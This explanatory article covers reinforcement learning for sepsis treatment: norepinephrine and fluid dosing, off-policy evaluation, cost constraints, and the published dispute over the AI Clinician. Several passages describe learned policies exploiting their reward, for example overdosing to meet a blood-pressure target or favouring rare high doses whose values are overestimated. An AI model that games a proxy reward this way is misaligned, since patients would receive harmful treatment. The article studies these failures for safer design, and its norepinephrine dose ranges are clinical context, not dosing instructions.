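# Specifying safe dosing and treatment policies for reinforcement learning in medicine

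## How treatment policies are learned from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximises a numerical score. Researchers have applied it to hospital care because treatment is also a sequence of decisions, in which a doctor adjusts a drug or a machine, watches the patient, and adjusts again. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 intensive care studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug doses. Much of the work concerns sepsis, including the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

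The agent has no medical knowledge beyond its data and its score. If a dangerous dose raises the score and nothing in the training rules it out, the agent will recommend that dose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give the example of a system rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets, which could cause long-term harm by giving too much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Safe dosing therefore depends partly on someone specifying mathematically the limits that doctors observe without stating them.

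### Septic shock and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. It affects about 49 million people a year and contributes to 13 million deaths, according to the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In septic shock, its most dangerous form, the blood vessels widen and stop responding normally, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood.

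While antibiotics act on the infection, doctors restore circulation mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the blood vessels, and vasopressors, which narrow them. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg adult), then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. The initial target is a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 mmHg in patients aged 65 and over.

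Too much of either treatment does harm. Prescott and colleagues link fluid overload to longer mechanical ventilation, worsening kidney injury and higher mortality. Yet once a patient has had the first 30 mL/kg of fluid, they suggest either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital. Clinicians vary widely in how they make this choice, and researchers hope that learning from patient records can reduce the variation.

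Norepinephrine, the first-choice vasopressor, acts on receptors in the vessel wall to make the muscle there contract. The body clears it fast, so the level in the blood closely follows the rate of the infusion pump. Its half-life is about 2.4 minutes, according to the prescribing information for Pfizer's *norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP*. Blood pressure settles within five minutes of starting the infusion, and the effect ends one to two minutes after stopping it. A doctor can therefore correct a wrong dose quickly, but stopping suddenly removes the patient's support almost at once. For this reason, Pfizer tells clinicians to reduce the flow gradually, and to check blood pressure every two minutes until it reaches the desired level and every five minutes after that.

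Clinicians state norepinephrine doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min) and convert doses of other vasopressors to norepinephrine equivalents. *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction* (Morales, Wendel-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured ordinary dosing practice in 4,086 septic shock patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Two reviews describe the upper end of the dose range: *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) and *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* (Bassi, Park and Azevedo, 2013).

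| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | Clinical meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 | Starting dose in many trials | Hiroto and colleagues |
| 0.24 | Median of patients' highest dose on day one; the middle half lay between 0.12 and 0.42 | Morales and colleagues |
| 0.3 | Median dose at which guideline panellists add vasopressin, a second drug | Prescott and colleagues |
| 0.3 and above | Pressure responds much less to further increases | Hiroto and colleagues |
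| Above 0.5 | Common threshold for refractory shock; 7% of intensive care patients in one study needed this much | Bassi and colleagues |
| 1.0 and above | High-dose therapy; 17% of patients survived in one study | Hiroto and colleagues |

Doses up to about 0.4 are thus usual, and doses above 0.5 are high. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports that 2.27% of physicians' doses in its sepsis data were above 0.75 and 1.71% were above 0.9.

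None of these figures is a safety limit. High doses disturb heart rhythm and can cut off blood to the fingers and limbs, but Hiroto and colleagues caution that the poor survival may only reflect how severe the shock was. Auchet, Regnier and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome of patients with septic shock and high-dose vasopressor therapy*, followed 106 patients who had all received at least 1 µg/kg/min for an hour or more. A ceiling just below 1 µg/kg/min would have ruled out the doses that doctors chose for all 106 patients, about 40% of whom were alive after 28 days.

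The 0.75 threshold that Fang and colleagues use comes from the same study, where it had a narrower meaning. Auchet and colleagues found that a *mean* dose above 0.75 over the whole course of treatment predicted death among patients already on very high doses. They also measured the drug as norepinephrine bitartrate, a salt that weighs 1.89 times as much as the active base. In the base units that MIMIC-IV uses, 0.75 is about 0.40, and roughly a quarter of the patients Morales and colleagues studied exceeded that on their first day.

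### One patient, three decisions

The usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, divides treatment into time steps. The designer chooses their length. Liu and colleagues describe ten-minute steps in a study of ventilator weaning and hourly steps in a study of blood sugar. The example here uses four-hour steps and an invented patient, a 70 kg woman with pneumonia and septic shock who has already had her first two litres of fluid. Her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 4.0 mmol/L.

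| Time | State | Action for the next four hours | Lactate afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | MAP 54, lactate 4.0, no vasopressor | Norepinephrine 0.10, fluid 500 mL | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Hour 4 | MAP 61, lactate 3.6 | Norepinephrine 0.20, fluid 250 mL | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Hour 8 | MAP 67, lactate 2.6 | Norepinephrine 0.15, no fluid | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The *state* is the description of the patient that the agent receives. In this example it consists of two measurements, but it often includes several dozen. The *action* is the treatment. A *transition* is the move to the next state. Transitions are probabilistic, so another patient in the same state at hour 4, on the same treatment, might have deteriorated. The *reward* is the score for the step, which here is the fall in lactate.

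The agent maximises the sum of rewards, usually with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards from the woman's treatment add up to 0.4 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 1.95. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to a treatment, or to a probability for each possible treatment. The clinician policy is the one the doctors followed, estimated from the records.

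Lactate is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the recovery the designer wants. Other designers reward survival alone, or build the reward from the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates organ dysfunction from 0 to 24. Any norepinephrine dose above 0.1 µg/kg/min gets the worst circulation score, as Morales and colleagues note. A reward built only on SOFA therefore penalizes crossing 0.1 but does not directly distinguish a dose of 0.15 from one of 3.0.

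Four hours is also a long time for a drug that acts in minutes. A nurse who checked pressure every five minutes would take 48 readings during one step and might change the dose after any of them, but the agent's data hold only one figure for the whole period.

### Why the history of doses matters

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: once the present state and action are known, the past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. In symbols,

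P(next state | current state, action) = P(next state | full history, action).

Whether this holds depends on what the designer puts into the state. Two patients might both have a MAP of 65 and a lactate of 2.6 while on norepinephrine at 0.20. One patient's dose has fallen from 0.60 since the morning, and the other's has risen from 0.05. Most doctors would think of weaning the first and worry about the second. If the state contains only present measurements, a policy has to treat both patients the same way. It also cannot detect an abrupt change of dose, because the state does not include the previous dose.

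Fang and colleagues plotted the vasopressor doses that physicians had given to patients in the same recorded state. The doses varied, which they attribute to the physicians' use of patient history. That is plausible, but physicians also differ in habit and notice things at the bedside that are not recorded, and either would produce the same variation.

A state without dose history lacks information relevant to the patient's prognosis. *Noradrenaline-trajectory phenotypes in septic shock* (Yonatan, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) grouped 1,111 Israeli and 9,343 American patients by the shape of their norepinephrine (noradrenaline) dosing over ten days. In both cohorts, the time taken to reach the highest dose and the total given on days two to four were among the main predictors of death. These findings do not show which dose would have been better.

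Two common fixes are to add past doses and recent trends to the state, or to use a model that takes the whole sequence of measurements and treatments as input.

### Learning from a fixed set of records

Medical studies mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from past records and never acts on a patient. An agent can learn a board game by trying moves and lowering its estimate of those that lose, but no hospital would let it learn vasopressor dosing by trial and error on patients. Most of the sepsis studies use MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV from the same hospital.

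Many of these methods estimate a value Q(s, a): the discounted reward to expect after action a in state s, if the best-looking actions follow. The program goes through the records and moves each estimate towards a target,

r + γ × (highest Q over all actions in the next state).

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value is unreliable when some actions are rare. Suppose that in one state 400 patients received about 0.2 µg/kg/min and 70% survived, while three received 1.2, a dose with a true survival rate of 30%. The probability that all three survive is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Across a thousand states like this one, about 27 will show a perfect record for the very high dose, and in those 27 the program will prefer it. Underestimates in other states don't cancel these errors, because the program selects actions whose values look too high and passes over those whose values look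 too low.

The error then spreads backward, because the inflated value enters the target for the previous step, and from there the target for the step before that. A neural network can also overestimate doses that never appear in the records, since it produces a value for any input, and far from the data that value may be meaningless. An agent learning a game would try the overrated move and see the result, but an agent learning from fixed records gets no new outcomes to correct its estimate. Estimates for very high doses are prone to this error because doctors seldom give such doses and the patients who receive them are unusual.

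### Judging a policy without using it

The same restriction applies to testing. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that a different policy, here the doctors', produced. The classic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Write π for the new policy and μ for the clinician policy. The weight of one patient's history is

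w = product over all time steps of π(action | state) / μ(action | state),

and the estimate for the new policy is the average of w × outcome over all patients.

In a small example, 25 patients each pass through two decisions between a low and a high dose. Doctors choose the low dose with probability 0.8 each time, and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.5. Each low dose in a patient's history contributes a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each high dose contributes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

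| Doses received | Patients | Survivors | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 16 | 12 | 0.39 |
| One low, one high | 8 | 4 | 1.56 |
| High, high | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |

Under the doctors' treatment, 17 of the 25 patients survived (68%). The weighted estimate for the new policy is (12 × 0.39 + 4 × 1.56 + 1 × 6.25) / 25, or about 69%. If the one patient with two high doses had died, the estimate would have been 44%, which is 25 percentage points lower.

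Statisticians measure this fragility with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 10 for the table's 25 patients, and it would be 1 for a policy that always gave the high dose. It shrinks further as treatments get longer. If doctors choose the high dose a fifth of the time, only about one patient in ten million receives it ten times in a row. Gottesman and colleagues report an effective sample size of a few dozen in a real cohort of 3,855 sepsis patients.

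The weights also depend on the recorded state. If doctors gave more of the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways the database does not capture, the estimate mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being sicker. Importance sampling does not remove this problem, which is called confounding by indication.

Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, where the new policy stays close to the doctors' own. This is a problem for safety because when an agent recommends a dose that doctors almost never give, the records contain very little evidence that could show the recommendation is wrong.

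### Adding a limit on cost

One response is to state the danger separately from the goal. In constrained reinforcement learning each step produces a reward r and also a cost c, a score for unsafe states or actions. Fang and colleagues write the problem in the standard way. Among all policies π, find the one that

maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ κ.

E stands for the expected value, an average over patients and over chance, and κ (kappa) is the permitted total of discounted cost. Call the first expectation R(π) and the second C(π). Programs often solve the problem in its Lagrangian form, which folds the limit into a single expression:

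L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − κ), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between changing the policy to increase L and adjusting the multiplier λ, which sets how heavily risk is penalized, until the policy meets the limit. The program raises λ while the cost exceeds κ and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below κ.

Suppose a cautious plan has an expected reward of 10 and a cost of 0.1, an aggressive plan has a reward of 12 and a cost of 1.0, and κ is 0.5. The aggressive plan has the higher L when the multiplier on cost is below about 2.2, and the cautious plan has the higher L when it is above that. The best permitted policy still uses the aggressive plan, even though that plan's cost is twice κ, because the limit applies to the average cost across patients. It picks the aggressive plan at random for about 44% of patients and the cautious plan for the rest, which makes the average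 cost 0.5.

A limit on the average cost can still allow some patients to receive doses far above the intended maximum. Suppose the cost is the amount by which a dose exceeds 0.5 µg/kg/min, the limit κ is 0.02 per patient, and there is no discounting. A policy that gives each of 100 patients a single dose of 0.52 meets the limit. So does a policy that keeps 99 patients at or below 0.5 and gives the last one a single dose of 2.5, because an excess of 2.0 averaged over 100 patients is also 0.02. If the cost is instead one point per violation, the same κ allows two in every 100 patients to receive one dose of any size. Discounting loosens the limit further for long stays. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as the same violation at the start.

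A designer who needs more than a limit on the average can cap each dose, limit the probability of any violation, or limit the mean cost among the worst-affected few per cent of patients. Setting κ to zero forbids every violation in theory, but it also forbids high doses for patients who may need them, such as those in the study by Auchet and colleagues.

### Penalties, constraints and loss terms

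The word "penalty" refers to several devices that behave differently. The simplest is a reward penalty, where the designer subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. The effect of a given multiple depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example above, a multiple of 1 leaves the aggressive plan ahead, 11.0 to 9.9, and a multiple of 3 puts the cautious plan ahead, 9.7 to 9.0. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, to 100 and 120, but leaves the costs unchanged, a multiple of 3 puts the aggressive plan ahead again, 117 to 99.7.

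With a cost constraint, the designer sets the limit κ and training finds the penalty weight λ. After the same rescaling, κ is still 0.5, and training raises λ from about 2.2 to about 22. For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian ranks policies exactly as a reward penalty of that size would, which helps explain why people confuse cost constraints with reward penalties.

A designer can also discourage sudden dose changes by adding a term to the training loss, the quantity that a program minimises while it fits its neural network. The loss is typically the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target, and the added term is a multiple of the dose change that the network currently recommends. This pushes the network towards smoother recommendations but leaves the reward unchanged, so the targets still include no penalty for a jump in dose. A reward penalty would enter the targets and affect the values of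 earlier steps, so training could favour raising the dose a step earlier to avoid a jump later. The loss term does not account for later jumps in this way. Its influence also depends on the size of the prediction errors, and it sets no limit on dose changes that anyone could check afterwards.

All of these methods need a cost function specified in advance. Fang and colleagues argue that specifying it is the hardest part in medicine, since a dose that one patient tolerates may kill another, and they try to infer it from what doctors did.

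## The AI Clinician and a reward for survival alone

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, rewarded the AI Clinician only for the patient's survival. It had to learn from past records which doses served that goal. The system had no cost function, and its reward did not include blood pressure, fluid overload or sudden changes of dose. Within four months, another group published a detailed critique of the system, and the developers replied a month later.

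### From records to a policy

The developers, most of them at Imperial College London and MIT, took 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III and divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. Each step held 48 variables, such as age, vital signs, laboratory values and treatment received. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group is one state, and the agent has no other information about the patient, so it cannot distinguish two patients in the same group. Two extra states represent survival and death.

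Each action combines one of five vasopressor levels with one of five fluid levels, giving 25 combinations. For both treatments, one level is zero and the other four are quartiles of the nonzero doses that doctors had given.

| Level | Vasopressor, highest dose in the step (µg/kg/min) | Fluid, total in the step (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
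| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The system recommends the median dose of the chosen level, so it can never recommend an absurd one. But a patient who received 0.5 counts as having had the same treatment as one who received 3.0.

The agent receives +100 at the end of each record if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The reward is zero at every earlier step. The discount factor is 0.99, so a late death counts almost as much as an early one.

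To learn from this, the program counted how often each action had led from each state to each other state, and dropped transitions that it had seen fewer than five times. The counts give a table of probabilities T(s′ | s, a). The program then applied policy iteration, which starts from a random policy π and alternates between two operations. It computes the value of every state under the current policy,

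V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′,

and then switches each state to the action with the highest expected value. When no switch improves anything, it stops. The result is the best possible policy for the table, and any error in the table passes straight into the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings. They estimated each policy's value on a held-out fifth of the MIMIC-III patients and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because those hospitals had no data on 90-day mortality.

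### More vasopressor, less fluid

Patients in the test hospitals received a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have given one 30% of the time. It also recommended less fluid. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four.

On the scale from −100 to 100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. These values can be converted to death rates. Without discounting, the value is 100 − 200 × mortality. With discounting, a patient who survives a full 72-hour record of 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%, which implies a value of about 56.6 for the doctors, close to the reported figure. By the same calculation, the policy's 84.5 implies that no patients die. Survivors with shorter records earn slightly more, so the estimate is compatible with some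 deaths, but with mortality of no more than about 8% even without discounting. That would still be about half the doctors' rate, an extraordinary improvement from adjusting two treatments. The estimate more likely rests on an unrepresentative group of patients, nearly all of whom survived.

The paper's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown why such a curve proves little. It plotted the curve for the team's own policy, for a policy that picked doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. All three gave the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more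 often, and most of the dose levels are so small that nearly any recommendation sits close to zero on the graph. Komorowski co-wrote that paper, which came out five months before the AI Clinician paper.

### Why giving no drugs scored above the doctors

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the developers had also estimated the value of a policy that never gave either drug, and that it scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Jeter and his co-authors argued that if a method scores leaving septic patients untreated above the doctors' care, it cannot be trusted when it scores the AI Clinician above that care too.

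The developers replied in March 2019 in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. This is correct, and Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect in their 2018 experiments. The developers denied that the same bias affected the AI Clinician's own score, arguing that a strong bias would have made the system recommend no treatment most of the time, which it did not do.

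That second argument fails because the system learned from the table of transitions, not from importance sampling. The developers used the importance sampling weights afterwards, to choose among the 500 candidate policies and estimate the chosen policy's value. A biased evaluation can overstate a policy's value without having affected how the policy was learned. Jeter and colleagues make the same mistake in the other direction when they write that importance sampling taught the agent to avoid treating very sick patients.

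Whether the test made the policy look better than it was depends on which patients were weighted most heavily. For the test, the developers softened the policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the other 1% evenly among the remaining 24 actions, which kept every patient's weight above zero. But if two patients differ at only one step, where one received the recommended action and the other received an equally common alternative, the first counts about 2,400 times as much (0.99 divided by 0.01/24). In practice, the estimate still depends on the few patients whose whole course of treatment came close to the recommendations.

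Gottesman and colleagues counted such patients for a similar policy, also built on 750 clusters of MIMIC-III data. Only 25 patients, fewer than 1% of the test group, had a full match. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps against 13 for the cohort. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Deaths can also drop out of the estimate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that an agent that withholds treatment only from critical patients would earn a high score for a terrible policy. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so the estimate gives them weights close to zero, and most of the deaths are among them. The developers explained the zero-drug anomaly correctly, but their explanation also weakens the estimate of 84.5.

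### An agent that left low pressure untreated

Jeter and colleagues had asked for the code in October 2018. While they waited, they built their own version from the published description. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and chose one-hour steps because vasopressors act quickly. In this sicker group, 40% of patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%.

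They then plotted its recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's MAP spent long periods below 65 mmHg, and the agent recommended no treatment. They reasoned that a reward for 90-day survival does not include blood pressure, so the agent never learned to use vasopressors to raise it.

Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a different and much smaller group, and that one patient proves nothing. These objections are correct. The reproduction also included only patients who had received both drugs, which removed one of the most important decisions, whether to start a drug at all. The chosen patient was unusual too, because the doctors had tolerated a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The plot therefore cannot show how the AI Clinician would have behaved.

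The fault it illustrates does occur, though. In their 2018 experiments, Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the agent rated aggressive doses as bad and had almost no records of what happens without them. A reward for survival alone does not protect against this confounding by indication. A direct reward for adequate blood pressure would at least have favored treating the low reading.

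### Doses that doctors rarely gave

The reply's main safety argument was that the AI Clinician could choose only among actions that doctors took fairly often. Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system with the developers' code and looked at the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest. On average, doctors had taken the recommended action 6.4 times per state, or 1.5% of the time. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the states, and in 49 of those the dose was in the upper half of the range. The 100 states covered about a quarter of all the recorded steps in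 training.

The cut-off of five observations explains much of this, because it is a fixed number, however common the state is. In one state, which occurred 632 times, doctors had most often given about 30 mL of fluid, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. Of the 161 patients who got this, 148 survived, or 92%. Six patients had received 848 mL with 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, and all six survived, so the policy recommended that treatment. If the heavier treatment made no difference to survival, all six would still survive 60% of the time. If it lowered survival to 80%, all six would survive 26% of the time.

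Ji and colleagues then read the notes of a patient in this state who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. She had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove it. The policy would have restarted fluids and vasopressors.

Ji and her co-authors found another consequence of putting the whole reward at the end of the record. The records stop after 20 steps, when many patients are still in intensive care, and the program attaches the ±100 to the last step as though the stay had ended there. In the resulting model, a stay can end suddenly at any time, even for a patient who needs support. When Ji's group simulated patients under the policy, 53% of those discharged alive were still on a vasopressor in their last step, compared with 5% in the real data. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the transition table by showing that it reproduced the average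 mortality and the average length of stay, but Ji's group showed that it produced far too many short stays.

Some of the recommendations that looked alarming were defensible. Jeter and colleagues said that giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure was harmful by definition. The developers answered that most of the recommended vasopressor doses were below 0.22 µg/kg/min, that low doses can spare patients large volumes of fluid, and that a recent randomised trial had found better control of shock when treatment began early. This makes an earlier, low-dose strategy a reasonable hypothesis, but it does not justify the recommendation for the woman after bypass surgery. The developers described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses, and a review of sepsis tools, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management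 in Sepsis*, still advises treating most such recommendations as hypotheses.

### Rewarding survival or rewarding blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues wanted intermediate rewards, such as rewards for keeping blood pressure or urine output in a normal range. The case for them is partly statistical. At a mortality of 20%, the ±100 reward has a standard deviation of 80 points, and a dose that improved survival by two percentage points would raise the expected reward by only 4. Even in a randomised comparison, about 3,200 patients would have to receive each dose before a difference of that size reached twice its standard error. The AI Clinician had to compare up to 25 actions in each of 750 states. Blood pressure responds within minutes, so a reward based on it makes the effect of each decision much easier to detect.

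Komorowski and colleagues replied that patients care about surviving, and that treatment can improve bedside measurements while lowering survival, citing trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation. The blood pressure evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they also say trials found no difference in mortality between pressure targets. But they were right to doubt 65 mmHg as a universal rule, and the current sepsis guideline accepts a lower target for older patients.

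A pressure reward could also go wrong, by encouraging overdosing. Suppose the agent earns one point for each step with a MAP of at least 65, and a patient on 0.10 µg/kg/min has a MAP of 62. A dose of 0.15 might be enough, but 0.60 would earn the same point and leave a wider margin against the next fall, so the agent would tend to choose it. Gottesman and colleagues warned of such overdosing in their 2019 guidelines, which Komorowski, Faisal and Celi co-wrote. They added that short-term goals in sepsis are hard to define because nobody has established the ideal targets.

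So a survival reward omits rules that every intensive care doctor follows, and a blood pressure reward can lead an agent to break other rules to satisfy one. Combining the two helps, but the designer then has to decide how much weight to give each. On the AI Clinician's scale, one percentage point of survival is worth two points. If each four-hour step with low pressure subtracts one point, the agent will accept eight hours of low pressure in return for a one-point gain in *estimated* survival. Whether the patient gets treated then depends on an estimate with the problems described in the previous section.

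Designers often reward a change in some overall measure of severity instead. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that adding a reward for changes in predicted mortality brought an agent's choices closer to the doctors'. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) combines a heavy penalty for death with a reward that falls by 0.125 for each point the SOFA score rises and increases by the same amount for each point it drops. If discounting is ignored, such changes add up to the difference between the first score and the last. A patient whose SOFA score goes from 8 to 14 and back to 8 therefore earns the same as a patient who stays at 8 throughout, so the reward does little to discourage a temporary collapse. The AI Clinician's developers later penalized particular hazardous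 decisions directly.

### How far the design choices change the policy

The reward is one of several choices a designer could reasonably make differently. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues tested another choice, how to group patients, by sorting them into 100 clusters and repeating the clustering from new random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

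In 2020, Lu, Shahn and colleagues ran a broader test in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* They used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), rather than the AI Clinician itself, and trained it on 7,956 MIMIC-III patients. Their baseline used one-hour steps, included past doses in the state, and rewarded any improvement in the predicted odds of surviving 30 days. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, compressed each patient's history into the state. They then changed one component at a time. For example, they replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar network that they had no reason to think was better or worse.

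| Policy | Steps with any vasopressor | Steps with any fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour steps | 16% | 40% |
| Agent, baseline | 60% | 32% |
| Agent, GRU instead of LSTM | 77% | 39% |
| Agent, past doses left out | 100% | almost 100% |
| Doctors, four-hour steps | 26% | 49% |
| Agent, four-hour steps | 71% | 68% |

Leaving out past doses had the largest effect, and Lu and colleagues explained why. Fluids and vasopressors do cumulative harm, so doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. Many of the worst outcomes therefore occur among patients who are currently getting little, and an agent trained without past doses learns to favor more treatment. Three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis had left past doses out.

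The long-term reward was based on how long patients survived, up to a year, and, for those who lived longer, on their SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant C set the balance between the two. At every value of C tested, the agent recommended high fluid doses more often than under the short-term reward, and its policies varied more between training runs. At C = 100, it recommended the maximum fluid level 40% of the time.

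The formula as printed may undermine this apparent support for Jeter and colleagues. It gives a patient who survives the year a reward of log(1 + (24 − SOFA)/C), which cannot exceed 0.22 at C = 100, while a patient who dies after six months gets log(1.5), or 0.41. If the program used the formula in that form, the agent at C = 100 received a larger reward for a death at six months than for a full recovery, and its heavy use of fluids is weak evidence about survival rewards in general.

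The confounding persisted when agents received a short-term reward at every step, so it did not depend on the long-term reward. Among patients with SOFA scores below 5, the agents with the short-term reward were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. Among the sickest patients, doctors commonly gave the maximum of both treatments, but these agents rarely did.

Finally, Lu and colleagues trained the baseline repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that initialise the network. The runs recommended noticeably different patterns of vasopressor use, yet their estimated values were too similar to justify choosing one over another. Lu and colleagues concluded that the learning problem was too loosely constrained, and called for better ways to build in clinicians' knowledge of reasonable doses.

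## Sudden vasopressor changes and the penalty added to stop them

Doctors normally raise and lower vasopressor doses gradually. This rule was missing from both the AI Clinician's reward and the blood pressure rewards that its critics wanted. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) found that an agent trained on MIMIC-III did not follow the rule, so they retrained it with two changes meant to make its doses steadier.

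A rapid fall in dose can cause acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure), because the drug's effect wears off within minutes. A rapid rise can cause hypertension or an irregular heartbeat. The British dosing instructions specify adjustments in steps of 0.05 to 0.1 µg/kg/min (Hospira, *Noradrenaline (Norepinephrine) 1 mg/ml Concentrate for Solution for Infusion*, 2024). Some patients react even to a routine pump changeover, which is meant to keep the dose constant. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* reports that about 15% of changeovers changed MAP by more than a quarter.

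### A reward built from SOFA, lactate and survival

The agent was an adaptation of a deep Q-network from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Like the AI Clinician, it works in four-hour steps and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Its reward is +15 at the end of the record for survival and −15 for death. At each earlier step, the reward is

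r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tanh function limits large values, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points in one step. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants to keep these rewards small compared with the reward for survival.

Lactate has the largest effect on the reward. A rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. Because the formula flattens large changes in lactate, the agent can score higher when a patient deteriorates suddenly and recovers slowly than when lactate never changes. If lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, the agent loses 2.0 points, but if it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the agent gains 6.1, a net gain of about 4 points, ignoring discounting.

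The formula does not include dose changes, and its SOFA term penalizes an increase from zero to 0.135 µg/kg/min as much as an increase from zero to 0.786. Others have kept using this reward, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) reports the same constants. Jia and colleagues also kept the formula, but based the final ±15 on 90-day survival instead of in-hospital survival, because some dying patients choose to go home.

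### Why the agent had no reason to change doses gradually

The 48 features that Raghu and colleagues list do not include any dose, so their agent did not receive the previous dose as an input. Jia and colleagues removed one feature, the time step, leaving 47. Their later journal paper includes past fluids and vasopressors among the features. But Carey, McInerney and colleagues, who rebuilt the model with Jia's help, write in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (2022) that the clinicians' doses are not features, which fits the count of 47.

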